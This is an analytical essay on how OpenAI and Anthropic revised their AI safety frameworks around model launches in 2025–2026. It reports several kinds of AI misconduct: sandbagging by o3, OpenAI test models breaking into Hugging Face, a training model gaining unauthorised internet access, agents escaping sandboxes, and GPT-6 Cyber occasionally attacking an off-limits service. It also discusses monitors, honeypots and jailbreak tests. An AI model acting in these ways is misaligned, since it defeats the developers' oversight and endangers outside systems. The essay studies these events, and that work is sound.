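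Mowshowitz objected more specifically to the requirement that a harm now be immediate or impossible to remedy to enter the framework, which he thinks is what excludes persuasion. In theory people can undo the effects of propaganda, but a sufficiently persuasive model could convince them not to. I think he is right about very persuasive models, which version 1 would have rated Critical, but OpenAI's argument is stronger for an AI that writes decent opinion pieces.

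Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune it would be troubling if companies deprioritized risks "just as AI systems seem to be inching up" on them. Persuasion partly fits that description, since OpenAI's recent models had reached Medium, one level below the point where release would have required stronger safeguards. But OpenAI kept the biology category, where it expected to cross the High threshold soon. If it had wanted to drop whichever category would soon require stronger safeguards, biology would have been the obvious choice. This is only moderate evidence in OpenAI's favour, because dropping biology would have been far harder to defend in public.

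OpenAI has not dropped the subject from all its policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, has a heading on harmful manipulation.

### If a rival releases a dangerous model

Version 2 also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that adjusting its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. In its announcement, OpenAI referred to a rival's "high-risk system", but the framework also applies the clause to Critical models.

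Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune that with the rewrite the company was signalling that nothing it says about safety is "carved in stone". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the race to the bottom was speeding up.

The two bloggers who examined the text most closely were less critical of this clause. Stein-Perlman doesn't trust OpenAI to remain more protective than its rivals, but he thinks a duty to announce the change is better than silence and might make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to name the rival and have a trusted outsider compare the safeguards. Otherwise, two companies could each relax their standards while calling the other reckless.

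OpenAI may also be able to accept weaker safeguards without formally adjusting its requirements. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival's model already gave novices most of the help that OpenAI's would, the group could conclude that OpenAI's model adds little risk and accept weaker safeguards. OpenAI would have to explain its decision to release the model, but the four conditions on adjusting its requirements would not clearly apply.

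None of this affected o3. The clause concerns safeguards for models at High or Critical, and OpenAI had placed o3 below High in every category.

### Misaligned models inside the company

Some changes made the framework stricter. The old text had one sentence on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It applied only to Critical risk and required dependable evidence that the model would not start Critical-risk tasks without explicit instructions. Version 2 requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. Such a model might be able to disable the monitoring meant to control it. Stein-Perlman considered this much better than the old sentence and thought the new framework's overall structure was more sensible.

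He and Mowshowitz both noticed that a model that reaches High in self-improvement, by making OpenAI's researchers much more productive, triggers only security controls. Yet such a model would be working on the next generation of AI, where sabotage could do lasting damage. Stein-Perlman also questioned OpenAI's possible use of good behaviour in tests as evidence that a model is aligned, since a scheming model could behave well in tests and misbehave rarely enough to escape notice.

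OpenAI also added a research category to the framework for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that o3 sometimes did this, even when its instructions gave it no goal. The new category may have come partly from OpenAI's testing of o3, though Axios linked it to a wider discussion in the industry. If so, the testing that led to o3's release also improved the framework.

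Mowshowitz still judged version 2 a step backwards overall, and the timing added to his worry that OpenAI's leadership would change any requirement that got in its way. He may be right about the company, but o3 is a weak example because the old requirements probably would not have hindered its release.

OpenAI left the safeguards for Critical models unspecified, which would matter for Astra in 2026.

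### ChatGPT agent and the first use of High

The new rule for High models first mattered in July 2025, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can browse websites and use a computer's command line. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the company treated the release as High in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards for that level. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary. Anthropic had made a similar decision about Opus 4 two months earlier.

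OpenAI had warned in February, and again with o3 in April, that its models were close to the threshold and that it expected them to cross it "in the near future". In June it said it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology, and described the safeguards it was preparing, including refusals, automated monitoring and action against accounts that misuse the models. The rule had been public for about three months by the time of the release.

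The old rule would probably have allowed ChatGPT agent too. OpenAI would have had to repeat the dangerous-capability tests on the safeguarded version and rate its risk Medium or lower. If the agent refused as consistently as o3 did, it would have scored low on those tests. OpenAI could also have cited the lack of definitive evidence to rate the agent Medium before safeguards, and then the release limit would not have required any further safeguards. The precautionary decision therefore probably affected how OpenAI protected the model more than the change in release rules did.

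OpenAI seems to have made this change more to prepare for a High model than to accommodate one. It expected a model to reach that level, replaced a poor method of checking safeguards, and published the new method months before using it. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" is still a weakness because it left OpenAI to decide how good the agent's safeguards had to be. A score under the old method would have allowed a firmer comparison with version 1, but by July OpenAI no longer had any reason to produce one.

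## What do Anthropic's revisions of 2026 show?

Anthropic revised its framework five times in 2026, but only the first revision, version 3.0 in February, removed a rule that could have blocked a model's release. The rule had required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards ready for models that passed the higher thresholds. Without it, Anthropic could in most circumstances have released a model even after finding that it had crossed one of those thresholds, though the finding would have been awkward for the company and created extra work.

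Two later revisions each made a threshold harder to reach shortly before a model launch. One changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which the next model would probably have met under the old wording.

| Version | Main change | Model in testing or about to launch |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February | Replaced binding safeguards for future models with plans, recommendations and regular reports | Mythos Preview, which staff began using that day |
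| 3.1, 2 April | Reworded the AI research threshold | Mythos Preview, released 5 days later |
| 3.2, 29 April | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews | Opus 4.8, released 29 days later |
| 3.3, 26 May | Reworded the threshold for novel weapons | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released 14 days later |
| 3.4, 8 July | Reworded the AI research threshold again and changed the rules on risk reports | Opus 5, released 16 days later |

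### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic's models had not yet reached three of the old policy's thresholds: AI R&D-4 (replacing a junior researcher), AI R&D-5 (dramatically faster AI progress) and CBRN-4 (helping state weapons programmes). GovAI reads the policy as implying a pause if the safeguards for these thresholds were not ready in time.

Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the implied pause and made protecting model weights from state-level attackers a recommendation for the whole industry. It also removed the AI R&D-4 threshold and the requirement to write a case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explaining why.

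In place of these requirements, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with an overall assessment of the danger from its models and its reasons for going ahead. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company grades itself on but doesn't promise to meet. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses the AI research threshold if the company has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched.

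Anthropic blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, as well as unclear tests and unworkable requirements. It had considered making the higher safety levels easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Instead, it openly restructured the policy before its models reached those levels. This was more honest than keeping the levels' names while weakening their requirements, but it also freed the next model from those requirements.

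GovAI preferred the rewrite to two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and paused, but it believed this would leave it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could also have kept the commitment and used the escape clause about less careful competitors, but this would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

GovAI still thought Anthropic could have committed to more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing very capable models. It worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Its analysis does not cover the timing. GovAI last updated it on 17 March, three weeks before Anthropic disclosed what else had happened on 24 February.

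### Mythos Preview arrived on the same day

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that staff began using an early version on 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect. Signs during training had suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic for the first time spent 24 hours checking a model's alignment before releasing it widely to staff. Anthropic therefore already expected its next model to be much stronger than Opus 4.6 when version 3.0 took effect.

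Anthropic's statement of 10 February, two weeks earlier, that AI R&D-4 was getting hard to rule out for Opus 4.6 seems unlikely to explain the revision, because crossing that threshold would have required little more of the company. It called for third-level security, which Anthropic had adopted in May 2025, and a written case about misalignment. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 with the statement.

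Version 3.0 also introduced a sabotage threshold, for models that staff rely on heavily and that have enough access to do lasting damage. Anthropic describes it as similar in spirit to AI R&D-4. The company therefore replaced a threshold that it said no model had crossed with one that it believes several of its past models would meet. This suggests that it was not trying to avoid finding that a model had crossed a threshold, although crossing the new one only obliges Anthropic to report on the risk.

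The more demanding thresholds were AI R&D-5 and CBRN-4. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to make a positive case that Mythos Preview was far enough below both. Six weeks later, it concluded that the model fell short of the new equivalents, but it was less confident in its conclusion about AI research than it had been for any earlier model. It is doubtful that this would have satisfied the old rule. If it did not, Anthropic would have needed stronger safeguards for Mythos Preview, including security against theft by state-level attackers, and would have had to pause training of equally capable models if that security was not ready in time.

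The best evidence that Anthropic wrote version 3.0 to accommodate a model is that the company removed the old burden of proof just as it was becoming hard to meet. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for a year, so test results from Mythos Preview can't have been the original reason for it, though they may have been a reason to finish it. The exact day is weaker evidence than it seems, because the old policy allowed about a month for tests and a decision, and Anthropic could have let staff use the model on 23 February without yet breaking any rule.

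Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0, on the same day it began using the new model internally. The most capable model the report discussed was Opus 4.6. Anthropic's new rules required a Risk Report to cover internal models once the company determined that they could pose significantly more risk than its public ones, and it may well not have determined this on the first day of use. But if Anthropic had wanted an excuse to leave the model out, it could have started using it a day later and avoided the question. The public learned about the model's risks 42 days after the report, when the model's system card came out.

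### Version 3.1 and the pace of AI research

In version 3.0, the AI research threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this with two alternatives:

- The models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
- AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research is largely responsible, so that progress could speed up further.

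According to a footnote, doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The footnote adds that doubling researchers' productivity is different, because twice as much work doesn't necessarily bring twice as much progress.

Anthropic announced on its policy page that readers had found the old wording unclear and that the new wording didn't significantly change the substance. In the change log inside the policy, Anthropic gives a slightly different account, calling the changes "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledging that the new definition involves "some substantive changes".

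The change log is more accurate. The revision replaced a baseline from a fixed period in the past with the speed at which AI would have advanced without AI's help. Nobody can observe that speed, so Anthropic has more room for judgement. However, the threshold also applies if AI could replace the whole research staff.

Anthropic reworded the threshold five days before releasing Mythos Preview, when staff had been using the model for 37 days. The company had introduced an index, adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI, that combines scores from many tests. On this index, with Mythos Preview included, recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as earlier progress, depending on where the company divided the two periods. A careless reader of the old threshold might have concluded that the model had crossed it.

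Anthropic concluded otherwise, for several reasons. The people behind the gains it could identify said they had made them without much help from AI. Any acceleration up to Mythos Preview, if AI caused it at all, came from earlier models. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall rate of progress, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It thought a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift.

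The staff's estimate that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive casts some doubt on Anthropic's claim that it only clarified the text. The company had acknowledged that the threshold in version 3.0 could be read as a doubling of researchers' productivity, a reading that version 3.1 ruled out. If the staff's estimate was right, Mythos Preview would have crossed the threshold under that reading.

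But it was never the natural reading, because the old sentence was about years of progress. It was also about what a model could do, so gains that people had made without the model didn't count towards it. Anthropic's main reason for its conclusion was that Mythos Preview didn't come close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. When Anthropic surveyed 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. An external partner found that the model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished research task, twice as many as Opus 4.6, but that it judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions.

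The assessment of Mythos Preview therefore probably didn't depend on the new wording, but the system card would have been harder to defend without it, since much of the argument relies on the distinction between productivity and progress. Anthropic may have found the ambiguity when it tried to apply the threshold to a real model, in which case the launch and the revision both resulted from the same work.

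Anthropic also changed which internal models its Risk Reports must cover. Version 3.0 required them to cover internal models that could be significantly riskier than Anthropic's public models. Version 3.1 changed the comparison to models in any earlier Risk Report, so once a report has covered one powerful internal model, later reports can leave out others that are no riskier. The change log doesn't list this edit, unless it counts as one of the "minor edits for style or clarity".

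### Version 3.2 and outside review

The 29 April revision only added oversight. Previously, Anthropic required an outside review of a Risk Report only if a model had crossed the AI research threshold and the report's public version left out important information. The company chose the reviewers in consultation with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under version 3.2, the trust can demand a review of any Risk Report, must approve the reviewers, and receives regular briefings.

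GovAI objected in its analysis of version 3.0 that outside review applied only under narrow conditions and that Anthropic would largely be "grading its own homework". Version 3.2 partly addresses these objections, but a review that the trust requests can stay private, and the trust can't block a launch.

Nothing about Opus 4.7, released 13 days earlier, or Opus 4.8 explains the timing of version 3.2. This version is a useful comparison because it shows that Anthropic also revises its policy when doing so gives it no more freedom. Version 3.1 contained a much weaker addition of this kind, a reminder that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

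### Would Mythos 5 have met the old weapons threshold?

Version 3.3 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 26 May, 14 days before the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. These are the same model, but Fable 5 is for general use and blocks dangerous requests. Mythos 5 lacks some of those blocks, and Anthropic offers it to a few trusted partners.

Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, called CB-2 in Anthropic's system cards. CB-1 is the threshold for helping novices with known weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the new CB-2 text, and its change log lists no changes to that text after 26 May.

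| | Versions 3.0 to 3.2 | From version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help | Stand in for the rare experts whose skill is the main barrier |
| Whom it helps | Attackers such as a moderately resourced team with expert support | A team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top PhD programmes |
| Which part of the work | Making or obtaining the weapon, and deploying it | The whole path from design to deployment |
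| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
| Baseline | None given | The best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic lowered the threshold for harm, so a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 is now enough, but it greatly raised the amount of help a model must give. A model that halves the time an expert team needs for half of the steps gives the team significant help, but it doesn't replace a specialist whose skills only hundreds of people in the world have.

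In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is very close to the old threshold, which a model met if it could significantly help moderately resourced teams with expert support, because a model that can significantly help a well-resourced team can presumably also help one with somewhat less money.

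The match isn't perfect, because the old threshold was about weapons far worse than COVID-19 and Anthropic's summary doesn't specify what kind of weapon Mythos 5 could help with. But the sentence comes directly after the finding on novel weapons, so it would be strange if Anthropic meant something much less serious.

The answer also depends on how strictly one reads "significantly help". Anthropic had already conceded in April, when it applied the old wording to Mythos Preview, that on "a very literal reading" that model and many others met the threshold, because they made attackers generally more productive. But it thought this reading missed the point of CB-2, which was supposed to signify a major change, like constant access to a world-leading expert. Anthropic argued that the threshold would be meaningless if it amounted to the same thing as CB-1.

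The tests of Mythos Preview followed that interpretation. More than a dozen experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time and 4 meant it offered rare insights that only a world-leading expert could. Anthropic would have treated ratings of 4 from a third of the experts as a meaningful sign of CB-2 capability. The median rating was 2, two biology experts chose 3, and nobody chose 4. In another trial, ten biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours each to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help. Graders judged none of the plans to be both strongly assisted by the model and likely to work.

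Those results make Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview understandable, but they also show how far its interpretation was from the old policy's text. In ordinary English, saving an expert meaningful time could well count as significant help. The policy used "significantly help" for both CB-1 and CB-2. The two thresholds differed in who received the help and how destructive the weapon was.

Mythos 5 would therefore probably have met the old threshold on an ordinary reading, or at least Anthropic could not easily have ruled that out. The model would have fallen short of the old threshold on Anthropic's interpretation from April, as it did under the new wording. The revision wrote that interpretation into the official text before Anthropic had to publish its judgement.

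### Repair or convenience?

Anthropic has a good argument that its revision corrected a mistake. It wrote in the Mythos Preview system card on 7 April that it would likely revise the threshold to match its intentions, seven weeks before it did so and nine weeks before it launched Mythos 5. Developers rarely give that much notice before loosening a safety framework. The faulty wording was also recent, from February.

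Versions of the policy from before February only partly support Anthropic's interpretation. Anthropic compares that interpretation with an earlier version, which described raising a team of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team. But the CBRN-4 threshold, added in March 2025, was about substantially increasing what a state programme could do, which is closer to the wording Anthropic dropped in May than to the new wording.

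The notice also came late relative to the evidence. By April, Anthropic knew from Mythos Preview that its models were becoming useful to experts, and by 26 May it presumably had many of the results for Mythos 5. In the change log, Anthropic explains only that the new threshold should "better track the threat model of concern". A reader would not learn from this that the amount of help required had gone up.

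The new wording may also make a crossing harder to prove. *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, an AI-generated summary of a forum post on gentic.news, relays the argument that no laboratory can ethically test whether a model helps someone build and release a new weapon from start to finish. A company therefore needs only one missing step to show that its model falls short, but it needs evidence about every step to show a crossing. The post proposes earlier warning levels based on things a company can measure, such as how much time a model saves or how often an expert must correct it.

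Under the policy Anthropic had until February, uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a threshold would have counted against the model. A judgement as unclear as the one about Mythos 5 might have triggered stronger safeguards without a finding that the model had crossed the threshold. Since version 3.0, the company only has to address whether it believes a model has crossed. The finding therefore depends more on the exact wording of CB-2, although it now has less influence on the release.

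The judgement has remained difficult. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it again found that the model couldn't functionally replace rare experts, and again acknowledged some uncertainty. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, highlights how much the finding depended on evaluations that take a lot of human work.

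### What a crossing would have cost

If Anthropic had declared CB-2 crossed in June, its policy would not have required it to withhold either model. For this threshold, Anthropic planned to cover more kinds of request with protections at least as strong as its existing ones, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and give policymakers advice on detecting them. Version 3.3 left these plans unchanged.

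Anthropic had already done much of this for Fable 5. It intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. This block was far broader than the older filters, which targeted dangerous content about weapons. For Mythos 5, Anthropic relied on vetting its partners, a form of access control that the policy counts as a protection.

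So Anthropic did not need to change the threshold to launch the models. This is strong evidence against the usual form of accommodation, in which the safeguards would have failed the old requirement. Anthropic also accepted a product that frustrated legitimate biologists, which suggests that it took the danger seriously.

Anthropic did avoid a public admission. Its next Risk Report would have had to discuss whether its safeguards met its recommendations for the whole industry. For CB-2, those probably include security against well-resourced attackers, roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels. Third-level security doesn't protect against states that specifically target Anthropic, so the company would probably have had to report that it had a model over the novel weapons threshold and that its security was weaker than it recommends to everyone else. No rule would have forced it to act on this,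 but journalists, governments and customers might have.

Crossing the threshold would have had much greater consequences a few months earlier. The old policy called for fourth-level safeguards at the higher thresholds, which Anthropic had never clearly defined, so it would have had to define them or pause. In February the company removed the consequences of crossing the threshold, and in May it redefined the threshold. Either change is easier to defend than both together, because a company that no longer has to pause can more easily keep a cautious threshold and admit when a model meets it.

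### Version 3.4 and the threshold Anthropic finally declared

On 8 July Anthropic changed the AI research threshold again. To meet the threshold under version 3.1, progress had to be twice as fast as it would be without AI. Under version 3.4, it must also be twice as fast as the fastest progress Anthropic sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Further acceleration must now seem "likely", whereas before it only had to be possible.

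Suppose Anthropic's best sustained pace without AI was 10 points a year on some index. Ideas are getting harder to find, so people working alone would now manage only 5, but with AI's help the company still makes 10. Under version 3.1, this meets the threshold because the actual pace is 10 / 5 = 2 times what it would be without AI. Under version 3.4, the company would also have to reach 2 × 10 = 20 points a year.

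Anthropic explained this in the change log. It wants the threshold to apply to a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development, and if progress is steady, there may be no such loop. This is a reasonable definition of the danger, but it means that AI could be doing half the work of advancing AI without the company having to declare anything.

The next launch was Opus 5, 16 days later, but it probably doesn't explain the change. Anthropic found Opus 5 about as capable at research as Mythos 5 and concluded that Opus 5 wasn't close to replacing the company's researchers. If the rewording was meant to accommodate a model, Mythos 5 and its successors are more likely. This suspicion is hard to dismiss, because METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July.

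Version 3.4 also loosened some rules on Risk Reports. Anthropic used to share the unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but now only has to share them with at least 200 employees. A report may now describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. Under this rule, Anthropic could have left Mythos Preview out of the February report without raising questions about the report's scope. The company justified the changes by citing its growth and the difficulty of adding very recent developments at short notice. Anthropic was already disclosing when it redacted something, and the new version requires it to.

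In November Anthropic declared the threshold met even under the more demanding wording from July's revision. The revision didn't prevent the declaration, though it may have delayed it.

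## What happened when OpenAI's Astra crossed a threshold before the framework was rewritten?

OpenAI applied its existing framework, version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025. In August 2026, it found that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack abilities. It slowed some of its work on the model and released it under version 2 about four weeks after the finding. Before the release, it also announced a rewrite of the framework, which it seems not to have published by the end of November.

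| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Other OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI pauses many research runs |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it will change the Preparedness Framework |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run it had held back |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra Critical and declares its safeguards sufficient |
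| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 5 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical |

### What version 2 required

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets given only a general goal. Version 2's one instruction for this level is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Elsewhere, the document also requires safeguards during the model's development that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

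So OpenAI had to write a standard and then meet it. Version 2 gives examples of safeguards for the High level but sets no standard for Critical, because OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far. It had almost 16 months to do so, but it released its first model at the High level for cybersecurity only in February 2026, six months before the Astra finding. This rapid progress may explain why the update was late.

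It is unclear when the duty to halt began. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that the company could not clear counted as having crossed the threshold. OpenAI's Version 2 has no equivalent rule. It requires extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, but the instruction to halt appears beside the threshold itself. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded the night before, after a few days of tests, that it could not rule out the Critical level. The company confirmed the level only on 1 September, in the same post that declared the safeguards sufficient, so a duty that began with that confirmation would never have halted anything.

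If the duty began on 7 August, OpenAI should have halted Astra's development until it had a Critical standard. By 18 August it was requiring its strictest level of security for Astra. On 1 September it said in general terms that the other safeguards had to stop attackers from using the model for serious attacks and contain the model quickly if it acted without authorisation. OpenAI may have settled all of this internally by 7 August, and the framework does not require it to publish the standard, so outsiders can't tell whether development continued for a time without one.

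### What stopped and what continued

OpenAI paused some kinds of work on Astra but never all of it. Other work could go on if it met the company's new security controls. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for doing them well.

| Work | What OpenAI did | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Paused right after the July breach | Case by case |
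| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, including some for Astra | Paused for two weeks after the breach | Smaller runs first, under stricter controls |
| A large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra | Held back for longer | 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the new controls | Paused from 7 August | As each piece of work met them; many had not by 18 August |
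| Astra work that met the controls | Continued | |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Held back | Still on hold on 1 September |

Only the pause on work that did not meet the new controls clearly resulted from crossing the threshold. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI dates the two-week pause to the period after the breach, so it was not the halt that version 2 calls for. OpenAI did not give the exact dates, so the pause may have ended before 7 August.

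The framework slowed OpenAI down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. OpenAI later confirmed that it had delayed parts of both development and release. The length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date. It was probably shorter than the 27 days between the first finding and the launch, since OpenAI would have needed some of them for testing anyway.

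OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the new rules added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

An incident on 20 September led to a broader stop than the Critical finding had. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a research model in training exploited a misconfigured network service and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

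### The breach and the threshold

The Astra finding or a separate breach in July could explain why OpenAI announced a rewrite on 18 August. During a test of their hacking abilities, some OpenAI models, not including Astra, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the breach and the Astra finding as distinct reasons for the company's new measures.

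The measures give some idea of which event led to which change. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Sol was rated High, so the Critical threshold can't be the reason for this rule. The breach is a much better explanation. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. The threshold finding did lead to another rule, added on 7 August, which requires monitoring whenever anyone uses Astra with tools.

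The two events also exposed different gaps in version 2. The breach happened during testing, which the framework's misalignment safeguards for High cyber models did not cover. OpenAI wants the new framework to bring its safeguards together "across training and deployment", which would help close this gap. Astra exposed the lack of a standard for Critical models.

Either event would have been a good reason to revise the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI stressed that its new measures were part of a broader tightening as models improve, not simply a reaction to the breach. This is plausible, because OpenAI had planned since 2025 to update the framework before reaching Critical, but it is also the explanation a company would prefer to give after an embarrassing accident. The timing doesn't show whether the breach prompted the revision,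 since the announcement came 11 days after the Astra finding and only about a month after the breach.

### Who decided that the safeguards were good enough?

OpenAI did, because version 2 leaves that decision to its leadership. On 1 September the company published some of its evidence:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used jailbreaks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.
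- In "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task, Astra never took the bait. Sol did so in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off.
- Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its actions.

These results show that Astra's safeguards were better than Sol's, but not that they were sufficient, because Astra is also a more dangerous model. Under Version 2, staff are to choose a measure for each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold" it has to reach. OpenAI did not give those thresholds in its September post, so readers can't tell whether 91.5% was a comfortable pass, a narrow one, or a failure that other safeguards had to make up for.

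The other safeguards could make a large difference. Suppose a separate monitor catches 90% of dangerous requests. If it fails independently of Astra's refusals, only 8.5% × 10% = 0.85% of the requests succeed. But someone who finds a phrasing that gets past both safeguards will succeed far more often, and can reuse it until OpenAI notices. The overall risk depends on how often the safeguards fail together, which can't be calculated from their separate scores.

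The Astra decision supports Zach Stein-Perlman's complaint on AI Lab Watch that version 2 "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI had reached the highest level in its framework, and the main test for release was still whether its own staff believed the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk.

Some of the evidence also changed after the launch. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in the model's system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. Improving tests is good practice, but OpenAI had made the release decision using tests it soon revised.

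### Criticism of the release, and OpenAI's answers

OpenAI is open to criticism for releasing Astra two days after confirming that the model had reached the most dangerous level in the framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the company's most capable broadly deployed model, so the release was more than a limited trial.

OpenAI's main answer is that the public can't use the abilities that led to Astra's Critical rating. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the controversy over the model, explains that the standard version refuses advanced security tasks, such as writing code that shows a flaw can be exploited. A small group of testers got access to these abilities first. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, and planned to relax them as it learned to distinguish that work from misuse.

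This is a reasonable way to release a dangerous model, and version 2 allows it. But it works only if people can't get around the restrictions, and OpenAI also judged whether they could.

Critics also questioned whether OpenAI was organised to make such a judgement. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. If the report was right, OpenAI broke up the team a few weeks before its first decision about a Critical model.

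In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. His accusation is much broader than the Astra decision, but it is a reason not to rely on OpenAI's word that its safeguards were sufficient.

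OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This access could make future decisions easier to check, but the agreement came more than two months after Astra's release.

The September incident happened 19 days after OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It doesn't show that the release decision was wrong, because it involved a model in training, which IT之家 does not identify as a version of Astra. But if that model was at the Critical level, OpenAI's safeguards during development failed at least briefly, and version 2 requires those safeguards too.

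### GPT-6 Cyber and the missing rewrite

OpenAI released a second model rated Critical while its framework was unchanged. The model, GPT-6 Cyber, is a version of Astra trained to find security flaws, test how attackers could exploit them, and help fix them. The broadcaster CNA reports that OpenAI rated it Critical, up from High for the previous model in the series, and released it on 5 November to a small group of vetted customers in Daybreak Red, OpenAI's programme for advanced authorised security work. The company planned to give the programme's other approved customers access within weeks.

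Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models escaped from isolated virtual environments and ran code on the host computers. OpenAI used what it learned to patch its own systems.

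In another test, GPT-6 Cyber left an off-limits service alone 99.93% of the time without special safety instructions, which means it attacked about seven times per 10,000 tests. With the instructions, it never attacked. OpenAI had reported no such attempts by Astra in its own honeypot tests, but the results may not be comparable because the tests may have differed.

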